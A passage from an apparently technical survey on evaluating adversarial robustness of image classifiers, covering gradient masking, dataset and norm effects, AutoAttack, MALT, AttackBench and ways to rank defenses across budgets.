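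The modified task can also omit the part of the defense that defeats the attack. On DUCAT, for example, a new last layer with two ordinary classes would remove the dummy classes that mislead AutoAttack. AutoAttack might then pass the test easily while still optimizing the wrong objective on the real defense. The tester could add a dummy class for each new class, but only after recognizing that the dummy classes matter. The transfer-failure indicator should work better here because many attacked pictures would fool the twenty-output network but not the complete defense, which is the condition that triggers it.

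### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a paper puts a deterministic denoising filter in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and reports 71% accuracy at 8/255. A tester gets these invented readings:

| Reading | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean pictures | 90% |
| FGSM at 8/255 | 78% |
| PGD at 8/255, 100 steps | 71% |
| PGD at 8/255, 200 steps | 71% |
| PGD at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 64% |
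| Square Attack at 8/255 | 52% |
| Pictures with zero or undefined gradients | 0 of 10 |
| Average change in loss close to the picture | 1% |
| PGD at 8/255 on the network without the filter | 44% |
| Planted examples found by PGD | 31% |
| Planted examples found by random search | 4% |

PGD has failed here, because no classifier can keep 64% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ against a working attack, and Square Attack found adversarial examples that PGD had missed. PGD still passes two of the basic checks, since it beats FGSM and doubling its steps makes no difference. The gradients aren't zero and the loss is stable, so plain rounding and jumps like those of k-Winners-Take-All are unlikely causes. PGD does much better without the filter, which suggests that its loss and step size are adequate. It also misses most of the planted examples, even though the tester has replaced the last layer.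 The most likely fault is that the filter's gradient is smooth but points in a poor direction, as in the second version of SABRE.

The tester should next run PGD with BPDA, using the identity function as the substitute for the filter. The classifier should be counted as failing on a picture if this attack, the original PGD or Square Attack succeeds on it. Square Attack alone already shows that robust accuracy is at most 52%, which refutes the paper's figure of 71%. If BPDA lowers robust accuracy to about 44%, no evidence remains that the filter helps. If BPDA barely changes robust accuracy and still leaves more than 10% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the identity function is probably a poor substitute for this filter, and the tester should train a smooth copy of the filter and use its gradient instead.

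## Why results differ between datasets

Suppose the tester in the worked diagnosis repairs the attack on the denoising filter. The corrected accuracy still applies only to CIFAR-10. The filter might depend on something peculiar to CIFAR-10 pictures, which a test on another dataset could reveal. Changing the dataset might also affect how well the attack searches, since an attack that tries every wrong class when there are ten classes may try only a few when there are a thousand. High accuracy on new data may therefore mean either that the defense works or that the attack fails, so the tester has to check the attack again on each dataset.

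### Detectors that worked on MNIST

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) used the targeted $\ell_2$ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack to test ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. The table shows how four of the detectors performed when the attack was not designed to evade them.

| What the detector uses | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| An extra class for adversarial examples | Caught 98.5% | Caught 70%, but rejected 40% of ordinary pictures |
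| Similarity to training pictures in the last hidden layer | Worked | 80% of adversarial examples looked more typical than the originals |
| Patterns that rarely occur in ordinary pictures | Worked | Found no difference |
| Disagreement between runs with some units randomly switched off | Caught 75% | Caught 95% |

The third detector shows how a defense can depend on a dataset. It uses principal component analysis, which describes each picture as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the training set. MNIST digits are centered and the border is almost always black, so the last 74 of the 784 patterns account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variation. Typical attacks slightly brighten some border pixels, which introduces these patterns and triggers the detector. CIFAR-10 photographs fill the whole frame, so they have no such border. Even on MNIST, an attacker can evade the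 detector by avoiding the last 74 patterns.

MNIST is also unusual in that most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. An attack with the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so rounding at 0.5 restores both. This is probably why the rounding version of SABRE kept some real robustness on MNIST but none on CIFAR-10, where most brightness values lie in between.

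The last row of the table shows that defenses don't always do worse on harder data. An adaptive attack fooled the random-switching detector 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed changes about five times as large as without the detector, whereas on MNIST the average $\ell_2$ change rose only from 2.05 to 3.68. But the CIFAR-10 changes, at 1.1, were still invisible, while the MNIST changes were close to noticeable. Which dataset the detector protected better therefore depends on whether we compare det
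ection rates, how much larger the changes had to be, or how visible they were.

Percentage increases can mislead when the starting value is tiny. Another detector raised the average change an attack needed on CIFAR-10 by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227. If the change is spread evenly over the image, it grows from about 0.8 to 1.0 brightness levels.

In one of the ten cases, both the dataset and the attack changed. The developers had tested a detector on ImageNet with an older attack, and its first stage detected 80% of the adversarial examples without any false alarms. Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack on smaller images. The first stage detected 62% of the adversarial examples on MNIST, with 37% false alarms, and 56% on CIFAR-10, with 40% false alarms. The stronger attack is the more likely cause of the drop, since accuracy was poor on both datasets, but only running both attacks on the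 same dataset could confirm this.

The classifier behind a detector can also affect its results. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a detector that compares a network's output for a picture with its output for a simplified copy. The detector gave false alarms on 1.7% of ordinary MNIST pictures and 20.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. The paper attributes the higher rate to the CIFAR-10 network, which classified only 78.3% of a sample of clean pictures correctly and often gave unstable answers. If that explanation is right, the same detector would give fewer false alarms with a more accurate network.

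Carlini and Wagner recommended testing defenses on more than MNIST. They considered CIFAR-10 a reasonable test in 2017 but expected that better defenses might need to be tested on harder datasets such as ImageNet.

### More classes, less data

Several properties change from one dataset to the next:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per picture | 784 | 3,072 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
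| Classes | 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Training pictures per class | About 6,000 | 5,000 | 500 | About 1,300 |
| Usual $\ell_\infty$ budget | 0.3 (about 77/255) | 8/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 |

The ImageNet size assumes the usual input of 224 by 224 pixels in three colors.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are useful to compare because their picture size and attack budget are the same. For each dataset, RobustBench lists a WideResNet-70-16 (a large convolutional network) trained by the same method with 50 million additional synthetic pictures. The network classifies 93.25% of clean pictures correctly and 70.69% under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% on CIFAR-100. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of the drop. Of the pictures that the network classifies correctly when clean, it still classifies about 76% correctly under attack on CIFAR-10 and 57% on CIFAR-100.

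One likely reason is that CIFAR-100 contains many similar classes, including several kinds of tree. An untargeted attack succeeds if it makes the classifier label an oak as a maple, which is usually easier than making it label a deer as a truck. CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many real training images per class as CIFAR-10. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two possible causes.

### Budgets and picture size

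Image size matters most for the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. If we enlarge a CIFAR-10 image sevenfold in each direction by copying pixels, it has the same dimensions as an ImageNet image, and each original value appears 49 times. The $\ell_2$ distance between any two images enlarged this way grows by a factor of $\sqrt{49} = 7$, though they look the same as before. The $\ell_\infty$ distance doesn't change.

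A fairer way to compare $\ell_2$ budgets is to calculate the root-mean-square change per number. For a budget $\varepsilon$ spread evenly over $d$ numbers, this is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{d}$. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is 0.5, and a common choice on ImageNet is 3.0:

$$255 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{3{,}072}} \approx 2.3 \qquad\qquad 255 \times \frac{3.0}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 2.0$$

The budgets of 0.5 and 3.0 allow average changes of about 2.3 and 2.0 brightness levels, even though the second budget is six times the first. The second budget would have to be 3.5 to allow exactly the same average change as the first.

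The two attacks would not be equally difficult even if the average change were the same, because an attacker doesn't have to spread the budget evenly. An $\ell_2$ budget of 3.0 lets the attacker change nine numbers from 0 to 1, which turns three black pixels white, while a budget of 0.5 is too small to change even one number that much. However, three pixels are a much smaller part of an ImageNet picture than of a CIFAR-10 picture. The $\ell_\infty$ budgets are also conventions, and it isn't known how much the smaller budget on ImageNet offsets the larger number of classes.

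For these reasons, 60% robust accuracy on ImageNet should not be read as worse than 70% on CIFAR-10. Random guessing would give 0.1% on ImageNet and 10% on CIFAR-10. Averaging the two figures is also misleading, because the perturbation budget chosen for each dataset can change which method has the higher average. Suppose method A scores 60% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on ImageNet, while method B scores 56% and 42%. A has the higher average, 50% against 49%. If the convention on ImageNet were 2/255 instead of 4/255, A might score 52% there and B 58%, and B would have the higher average, 57% against 56%. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, compared ten ImageNet models and found that every one moved at least two places in the $\ell_\infty$ ranking when the budget changed.

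It is better to compare each defense with the same baseline on each dataset and report the differences separately than to average them. For example, a gain of 3 points on CIFAR-10 and a loss of 2 on ImageNet is more informative than an average gain of half a point.

### Which wrong classes an attack tries

The number of classes also affects the attack. AutoAttack's two targeted components, Auto-PGD with the DLR loss and FAB, each target the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, so both components target all of them. On CIFAR-100 they target nine of 99, and on ImageNet nine of 999. The other two components are untargeted and can end in any class, but no component specifically targets the remaining 990 wrong classes on ImageNet.

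Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, argue that the highest logits are not always the best targets. A class may have a high logit that is hard to raise further relative to the correct class, while a class with a lower logit may catch up quickly. Their method, MALT, estimates the distance to each wrong class $j$ in much the same way as FAB, but only once, from the original picture $x$:

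$$d_j = \frac{z_\ell(x) - z_j(x)}{\left\|\nabla z_\ell(x) - \nabla z_j(x)\right\|}$$

Here $\ell$ is the class the network currently predicts. The numerator is the lead that the attack must overcome, and the denominator is how fast that lead can shrink. For example, suppose the predicted class has a logit of 10:

| Wrong class | Logit | Lead to overcome | Length of gradient difference | Estimated distance |
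|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Sofa | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |

AutoAttack would rank the wolf higher as a target, while MALT would rank the sofa higher. For a linear classifier, the formula gives the exact $\ell_2$ distance to the boundary. For a neural network, it gives an approximation that works if the gradients change little within the budget. The main experiments used $\ell_\infty$ budgets, for which the exact linear formula would use the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient difference.

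In the experiments, MALT estimated the distance to each of the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, then ran Auto-PGD with the DLR loss toward each of the nine with the smallest estimates.

On nine adversarially trained networks, MALT broke every picture that AutoAttack broke and, on eight of them, a few more:

| Dataset | Networks tested | Further drop in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 4 | 0 to 0.07 points |
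| ImageNet, 4/255 | 5 | 0.02 to 0.06 points |

A difference of 0.07 percentage points is seven images out of 10,000 on CIFAR-100, and 0.06 points is three out of 5,000 on ImageNet. In two of the ImageNet examples, the target classes that succeeded had the 18th- and 52nd-highest logits, so AutoAttack had not targeted them. RobustBench now uses MALT's results for two CIFAR-100 networks, including the top-ranked one, whose score fell from 42.67% to 42.66%.

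AutoAttack's narrow choice of targets therefore seems to do little harm on ordinary robust networks. MALT's larger benefit is speed. It needs at most about 1,900 passes through the network per image, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack, and ran about five times faster on ImageNet.

These results do not show how many pictures an attack on all 999 wrong classes would break. Melamed and colleagues also scored all the wrong classes on one ImageNet network and got the same accuracy, but they still attacked only nine. Attacking all 999 for 100 steps each would take about 200,000 passes per picture, roughly 20 times as many as AutoAttack. This would be practical for a few hundred of the pictures that survived AutoAttack. It would be most useful against a defense that changes the order of the logits, since both methods begin with the classes that have the highest logits.

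The choice of attack can matter much more than the choice of targets. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for 100-step PGD and AutoAttack on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The eleven robust networks were 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points more accurate under PGD than under AutoAttack. The ranking of two networks also changed, with WideResNet-50-2 ahead of XCiT-S12, a small transformer, under PGD (48.4% to 46.0%) but behind it under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%).

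### WideResNets and transformers

Conclusions about network design also depend on the dataset. A convolutional network, such as a WideResNet, applies small filters across the picture. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and combines information from all of them at every layer. WideResNets lead RobustBench on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while transformers lead on ImageNet. The last column of the table comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025).

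| Dataset and $\ell_\infty$ budget | Best WideResNet on RobustBench | Best transformer on RobustBench | Transformer by Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.71% | 57.58% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 42.66% | 35.08% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 48.94% | 59.68% | Not tested |

Wu and colleagues suspected that transformers had done badly on CIFAR because they overfit small training sets, so they trained transformers on a mixture of real images and images from a diffusion model. In one test, a medium-sized transformer's accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack rose from 56.85% when it was trained only on CIFAR-10 images to 73.77% when 90% of its training images were synthetic.

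Training time also mattered. The network that scored 74.97% trained for 10,000 epochs, five times as long as the WideResNet-70-16 it was meant to beat. With 2,000 epochs each, the medium-sized transformer scored 71.31% and the WideResNet 70.69%, a difference of 62 test pictures. The transformer had about a third as many parameters. Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack themselves, and their networks are not on the April 2026 leaderboard, but AutoAttack has been reliable on networks like these, which have no unusual parts. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that transformers can't be robust on small pictures, but it doesn't show that they are much better than WideResNets given the same data and training time.

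The transformers' lead on ImageNet also needs qualification, because robust accuracy varies widely even within one transformer design. The model list by Croce and colleagues includes four Swin-B networks, with robust accuracies from 38.30% to 56.16%. This 18-point range is larger than the 11-point gap between the best transformer and the best WideResNet. Differences in training must account for much of the range.

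Newer convolutional networks also come close to transformers. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional design from 2022, scores 58.48% on ImageNet, compared with 59.56% for a Swin-L transformer from the same study. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) replaced the first layer of ConvNeXts and transformers, which cuts the picture into patches, with a few convolutional layers. Its most robust $\ell_\infty$ networks were ConvNeXts. At the medium size, for example, the modified ConvNeXt scores 56.14% and the modified transformer 54.66%.

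Wang (2024) notes in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* that recent gains on CIFAR-10 came from tens of millions of extra images, while those on ImageNet came from larger networks. A ranking of designs on either dataset therefore partly reflects which designs were given more data, made larger or trained longer.

### ImageNet standings

At 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$, the top five networks in the model list by Croce and colleagues are:

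| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, with MIMIR training | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| Swin-L, 2023 | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L combined (MixedNUTS) | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| ConvNeXt-L, 2023 | 78.02% | 58.48% |

As on CIFAR-10, higher figures may exist outside the list. The best WideResNet is in 17th place.

The first two networks are practically tied. Their scores differ by 0.12 points, which is six pictures if the test set has 5,000. That is the number in the maintainers' example command, and it fits the scores, which are all multiples of 0.02%. Different software versions can change a score by more than this gap. When Melamed and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the second network, they got 59.90% instead of 59.56%, and they attribute such differences to newer versions of the software libraries. That 0.34-point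 change would have put the network in first place, and it is more than five times the improvement from MALT on the same network. The improvement from MALT was measurable only because both attacks ran with the same software.

Smaller test sets cause larger shifts. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used 1,000 pictures. All eleven of the networks mentioned above scored higher than on the larger set, by 0.5 to 2.0 points:

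| Network | AutoAttack, 1,000 pictures | Model list, 5,000 pictures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, 2022 | 38.8% | 38.30% | 0.5 |
| WideResNet-50-2, 2020 | 40.0% | 38.14% | 1.9 |
| XCiT-L12 | 49.6% | 47.60% | 2.0 |
| ViT-S with convolutional first layers | 49.5% | 48.08% | 1.4 |
| RaWideResNet-101-2 | 49.6% | 48.94% | 0.7 |

Each difference is within the margin of error for 1,000 pictures, which is about 3 points. All eleven networks classified the same pictures, so their errors are not independent, and chance could raise all their scores together. Clean accuracy was also higher for all eleven, by 0.6 to 2.2 points. The sample was probably a little easier than the larger set, and the attack was no weaker.

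The easier sample raised some scores more than others, enough to reverse the order of two models. XCiT-L12 beats the ViT-S by one picture on the sample but loses by 24 on the larger set. Developers who test a new defense on 1,000 pictures should therefore compare it with baselines tested on the same pictures. If they take the baseline from the leaderboard instead, an easy sample alone could produce an apparent gain of 2 points.

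### Vision-language classifiers

The classifiers described so far have a fixed list of classes. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures paired with captions. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with short texts such as "a photo of a beagle" and chooses the best match. Changing the texts changes the classes, so a tester can run the same network on pet breeds, textures or ordinary objects without retraining it. Researchers therefore often test defenses for such models on many datasets.

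In one experiment, *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) trained its defense on ImageNet for five epochs, using two steps of PGD at 1/255, and tested it on eight other datasets with 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. This is a good test of whether the defense carries over to new classes and images, but a weaker test of the attack, because all eight results depend on PGD.

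The paper reported AutoAttack results on two datasets, OxfordPets (cat and dog breeds) and DTD (textures), after training on 16 images per class. But its version of AutoAttack included only the two forms of Auto-PGD, without FAB or Square Attack. Croce and colleagues describe the same pair as a version that needs less computation, and they use the full suite for the leaderboard. The omission matters because Square Attack is the component most likely to reveal masked gradients. The paper cites earlier work for the shortened version, so other results for vision-language models may have the same limitation.

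On OxfordPets, the defense kept 68.93% accuracy at 4/255, although its training attack used only 1/255. This could be real robustness, since telling 37 breeds apart is a different task from telling apart 1,000 ImageNet classes. But accuracy this high at four times the training budget needs further checks, and Square Attack and a plot of accuracy against the budget would be easy first ones. If the defense adjusts its text prompts for each image, an adaptive attack also has to calculate gradients through that adjustment.

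### The same mistake on every dataset

Agreement between datasets is convincing only if the attack could have failed on one and succeeded on another. Suppose a weak attack has a 50% chance of missing a defense's weakness. If its failures on eight datasets were independent, it would miss the weakness on all eight only 0.4% of the time. But if it fails because a component of the defense hides the gradient, and all eight tests include that component, the chance of missing the weakness on all eight is still 50%, so the other seven datasets add no evidence that the attack works.

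Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appeared to improve robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Its ImageNet score was 62.12% according to *VanillaBench*, but the model list now gives 58.92%, which is lower than the plain Swin-L's 59.56%. DUCAT's dummy classes also caused AutoAttack to overestimate robustness on both CIFAR datasets.

In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) tests a new defense on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The defense gives each class a typical set of features, called a prototype, and chooses the class whose prototype is nearest to the picture's features. It calculates some of the prototypes from the network's predictions for the current batch of pictures. A tiny change to a picture can alter one of those predictions and change the prototypes abruptly, which makes gradients unreliable for finding adversarial examples. Wang warns that a standard gradient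 attack would make the defense look more robust than it is, and instead makes adversarial examples on several smoother substitutes, including the original network without the new component.

This is a much better response than adding a fourth dataset, but the result still depends on how closely the substitutes resemble the defense. If a picture's classification depends on the other pictures in its batch, the tester also has to state in the threat model whether the attacker can choose those pictures, and apply the same rule to all three datasets.

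## Testing across several norms and perturbation sizes

A defense can do well on several datasets at the usual $\ell_\infty$ budgets and still fail at slightly larger ones, or under a different norm. To find such failures, testers measure robust accuracy over a range of budgets and norms.

### Robustness curves and minimum-norm attacks

A robustness curve gives a classifier's robust accuracy at every budget. It starts at the clean accuracy, where the budget is zero, and falls as the budget grows. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed such curves as a replacement for figures at a single budget. Two invented CIFAR-10 models show why the choice of budget matters:

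| $\ell_\infty$ budget | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 84% | 75% | 55% | 30% | 10% |
| Model B | 84% | 78% | 72% | 58% | 42% | 26% |

Model A leads model B by 3 points at a perturbation budget of 4/255 but trails it by 3 points at 8/255. Both results are correct, but reporting only one would mislead a reader who cared about the other budget. This also happens with real models. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) compared five CIFAR-10 classifiers and found that their ranking changed with the budget, because several of their robustness curves crossed.

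Running an attack like PGD separately at every budget would be slow. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong, as FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack do. Let $d(x)$ be the size of the smallest successful change it finds for picture $x$, with $d(x)=0$ if the classifier is already wrong. The whole curve follows from these distances:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}\left[d(x) > \varepsilon\right]$$

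For example, if five pictures have distances $d(x)$ of 0, 3, 7, 9 and 14 brightness levels, accuracy is 80% on clean pictures, 60% at a budget of 4 levels, 40% at 8 and 20% at 12. The attack may miss a smaller change, so $d(x)$ may be above the true minimum but never below it, and the curve is an upper bound on robust accuracy at every budget.

A tester can also get a curve from a fixed-budget attack by repeating it with different budgets to find the smallest one at which it succeeds. Scionis and colleagues avoid the repetition by letting Auto-PGD change its budget as it runs. Their version estimates the distance to the decision boundary from the gradient and sets the budget to that distance. It shrinks the budget toward the size of the smallest successful change so far after a success, and enlarges it after a failure. These adjustments get smaller during the run.

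A curve of accuracy against perturbation size can't rise if it is built from minimum distances, so looking for a rise no longer helps to find a faulty attack, though checking that accuracy reaches zero still does.

### AttackBench's optimality score

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) used robustness curves to compare attacks. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet networks. Each attack could make at most 2,000 queries per image, where each forward or backward pass through the network counted as one query. The software recorded the best adversarial example each attack found, even if the attack would have returned a later, worse one.

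The optimality score compares each attack with the best result that any attack achieved on each picture. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the budget at which this best-of-all curve reaches zero, and let $S_a$ and $S_{\text{best}}$ be the areas under the attack's curve and the best-of-all curve up to $\varepsilon_0$. The score is

$$\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - S_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - S_{\text{best}}}$$

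It is 1 for an attack that matches the best result on every picture and 0 for one that finds nothing within $\varepsilon_0$. Take four pictures that the classifier gets right without an attack:

| Picture | Attack A | Attack B | Best of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

With $\varepsilon_0 = 8$, the area under a curve equals the average distance, counting any distance above $\varepsilon_0$ as $\varepsilon_0$. The area is 4.75 for the best-of-both curve, 5 for attack A and 5.5 for attack B. Attack A scores $(8-5)/(8-4.75)$, or 92%, and B scores 77%.

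If a third attack succeeds with distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the best-of-all curve reaches zero at 4 and A's score falls to 33%, although A has not changed. "Optimal" in this work means best among the attacks tried. If every attack in the pool uses gradients and a defense masks those gradients, an attack can score 100% while missing most of the adversarial examples.

No attack in Cinà and colleagues' tests averaged 100% across the networks. On CIFAR-10, the best attack scored 97.6% in $\ell_\infty$ and 92.9% in $\ell_2$, so combining attacks should tighten the estimate.

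Scores sometimes differed more between implementations of the same attack than between attacks. Auto-PGD in $\ell_1$ scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original code but about 26% in the ART library, which used up its queries on five random starts instead of one. On ImageNet in $\ell_\infty$, Auto-PGD scored 97% in one library and 39.1% in the original code. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the library used the DLR loss, while the original code used cross-entropy.

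An attack with a low average score can still be useful. The Brendel and Bethge attack was among the worst on CIFAR-10, but it helped reduce Ensemble Diversity's accuracy to 0%. In one library, it fooled the networks on only 38% to 43% of images even with no limit on the size of the change, which suggests a fault in how the attack ran.

### Ensembles built for a query budget

In a July 2026 preprint, Scionis and colleagues used this scoring method to build attack ensembles. They started with seven minimum-norm attacks, not all of which work in every norm. Each could run untargeted or target each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, and most could restart from random points. An ensemble's distance for an image is the smallest distance that any of its members finds.

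Running the whole pool would be expensive, so they divided a limited number of queries among the attacks with a greedy algorithm. It starts with no queries assigned. At each step, it considers giving one attack more queries and calculates

$$\frac{\text{gain in average optimality}}{\text{extra queries}}$$

The algorithm makes the change that raises the score most per query, and repeats until the queries run out or nothing improves the score. Suppose 200 more queries for one attack would add 0.4 points of optimality, while 100 more for another would add 0.3. The algorithm picks the second, because it gains 0.003 points per query instead of 0.002. The resulting division of queries isn't guaranteed to be the best possible, but each larger ensemble extends the smaller ones, so a tester can start with 4,000 queries per picture and continue to 8,000 or 12,000.

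The study covered 30 defended models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. The algorithm used 17 to divide the queries, and the other 13 were held out for testing. Scionis and colleagues estimated AutoAttack's curve by running it at ten budgets and joining the points with straight lines. The table gives the number of held-out models on which the 12,000-query ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack.

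| Norm | Whole curve | Usual budget only | Average accuracy at usual budget, relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| $\ell_2$ | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The whole-curve comparison favors the ensembles in two ways. The pool that defines a score of 100% contains the ensembles' own attacks but not AutoAttack, so an adversarial example that only AutoAttack finds doesn't lower their scores. AutoAttack's curve is also approximated by straight lines between ten budgets, which makes AutoAttack look weaker wherever its true curve falls below those lines. In $\ell_\infty$, the average scores are 99.57% for the ensemble and 99.23% for AutoAttack, so a small bias could matter.

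Neither problem affects the results at the usual budgets. Those results are a good reason to add the ensembles to $\ell_2$ tests, especially on networks trained for another norm. On one ImageNet network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 3.0 was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. For claims at 8/255 or 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger and uses fewer queries, averaging at most 6,691 per picture on any held-out model in that norm.

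The pool contains only white-box gradient attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't reliably test defenses that mask gradients. AutoAttack, by contrast, includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. The lack of other attacks also weakens a shortcut that Scionis and colleagues recommend. If a new defense's curve after 4,000 queries lies entirely below an established defense's curve after 12,000, they say that the new one is less robust and the tester can stop. More queries can only lower the new curve, but the established defense's curve is also an upper bound on its robustness, and an attack outside the pool might lower it much further. The shortcut can therefore rank the two defenses against this pool, but it can't establish which is more robust.

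### Ranking defenses by area

Scionis and colleagues also rank defenses without choosing a single perturbation budget. For each image, they take the largest distance that any defense achieves, and they use these distances to define an ideal curve. A defense's score is the area under its curve divided by the area under the ideal one.

This score has a simpler form. A picture with distance $d(x)$ adds $1/n$ to the height of the curve from zero up to $d(x)$, and so adds $d(x)/n$ to the area. The area is therefore the average distance, and the score for defense $f$ is

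$$\frac{\sum_x d_f(x)}{\sum_x \max_g d_g(x)}$$

where $g$ ranges over all the defenses in the comparison.

Ranking classifiers by average distance avoids choosing a budget, but it gives the most weight to the pictures that are hardest to attack. Suppose an attack needs a change of 0.6 to fool one classifier on every picture. A second classifier is already wrong on half the pictures, and the attack needs a change of 1.4 on the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.7 against 0.6, but at a budget of 0.5 its robust accuracy is 50%, while the first classifier's is 100%. The same problem affects ranking by the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget, because that area equals the average distance. A reader who cares about a particular range of budgets should compare the curves over that range.

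Two CIFAR-10 defenses can rank differently at a single perturbation size than over a range of sizes. At an $\ell_2$ perturbation size of 0.5, a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks keeps 70.3% accuracy, while one trained against $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks together keeps 58.9%. Their accuracy curves cross at larger sizes, and the second network has a slightly higher score for area under the curve, 60.4% against 59.5%.

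Such reversals seem to matter less for the $\ell_\infty$ leaderboards. Scionis and colleagues report only one pair of models whose $\ell_\infty$ curves cross beyond the usual budget. One crossing moves two models by one place each, but every model in the ImageNet $\ell_\infty$ ranking moved at least two places. Most of the movement must therefore happen at budgets below 4/255, although the preprint's introduction describes it as happening beyond the usual budget. As the budget shrinks, the ranking increasingly reflects clean accuracy, and many of the shifts are probably the familiar trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Some may also be noise, since the top two models under AutoAttack at 4/255 differ by one image in 1,000.

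The evidence for instability is stronger in $\ell_2$ on CIFAR-10, where 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places over the range of budgets.

### Robustness to one norm and to several

The norm affects the rankings more than the budget does. The table gives the places of five CIFAR-10 networks, out of 20, when Scionis and colleagues rank them by area:

| Trained against | $\ell_0$ | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
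|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| $\ell_1$ | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| $\ell_2$ | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ together | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

These networks differ in more than their training norm, and on ImageNet three networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks rank near the top in all four norms. Still, a network that ranks first in $\ell_\infty$ does not necessarily rank well in the other norms.

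A tester who wants one figure for several norms can count a picture as correct only if it survives the attacks in all of them. This is accuracy against the union of the attacks. With $s_k(x)=1$ if picture $x$ survives under threat model $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $K$ threat models,

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \min_k s_k(x)}_{\text{union accuracy}} \;\le\; \min_k \frac{1}{n}\sum_x s_k(x) \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{1}{n}\sum_x s_k(x)}_{\text{average accuracy}}$$

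The average accuracy across norms is the accuracy against an attacker who picks a norm at random, without checking which one works. That is an odd attacker to assume, but the average has a meaning, unlike an average over attacks on the same permitted set. Union accuracy is the accuracy against an attacker who can try all the norms.

The two measures can rank defenses differently. The last column below is the lowest of the three accuracies, which union accuracy can't exceed. Union accuracy may be lower, and computing it requires the results for each image.

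| Trained against | $\ell_1$ at 12 | $\ell_2$ at 0.5 | $\ell_\infty$ at 8/255 | Average | Union, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 10.4% | 70.3% | 67.8% | 49.5% | 10.4% |
| $\ell_1$ | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% | 49.9% | 35.7% |
| All three | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% | 45.1% | 36.0% |

The first two networks have almost the same average accuracy, but the first misclassifies nearly nine in ten images under attacks within the $\ell_1$ budget. The network trained against all three norms has the lowest average accuracy but the highest upper bound on union accuracy.

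### MultiRobustBench

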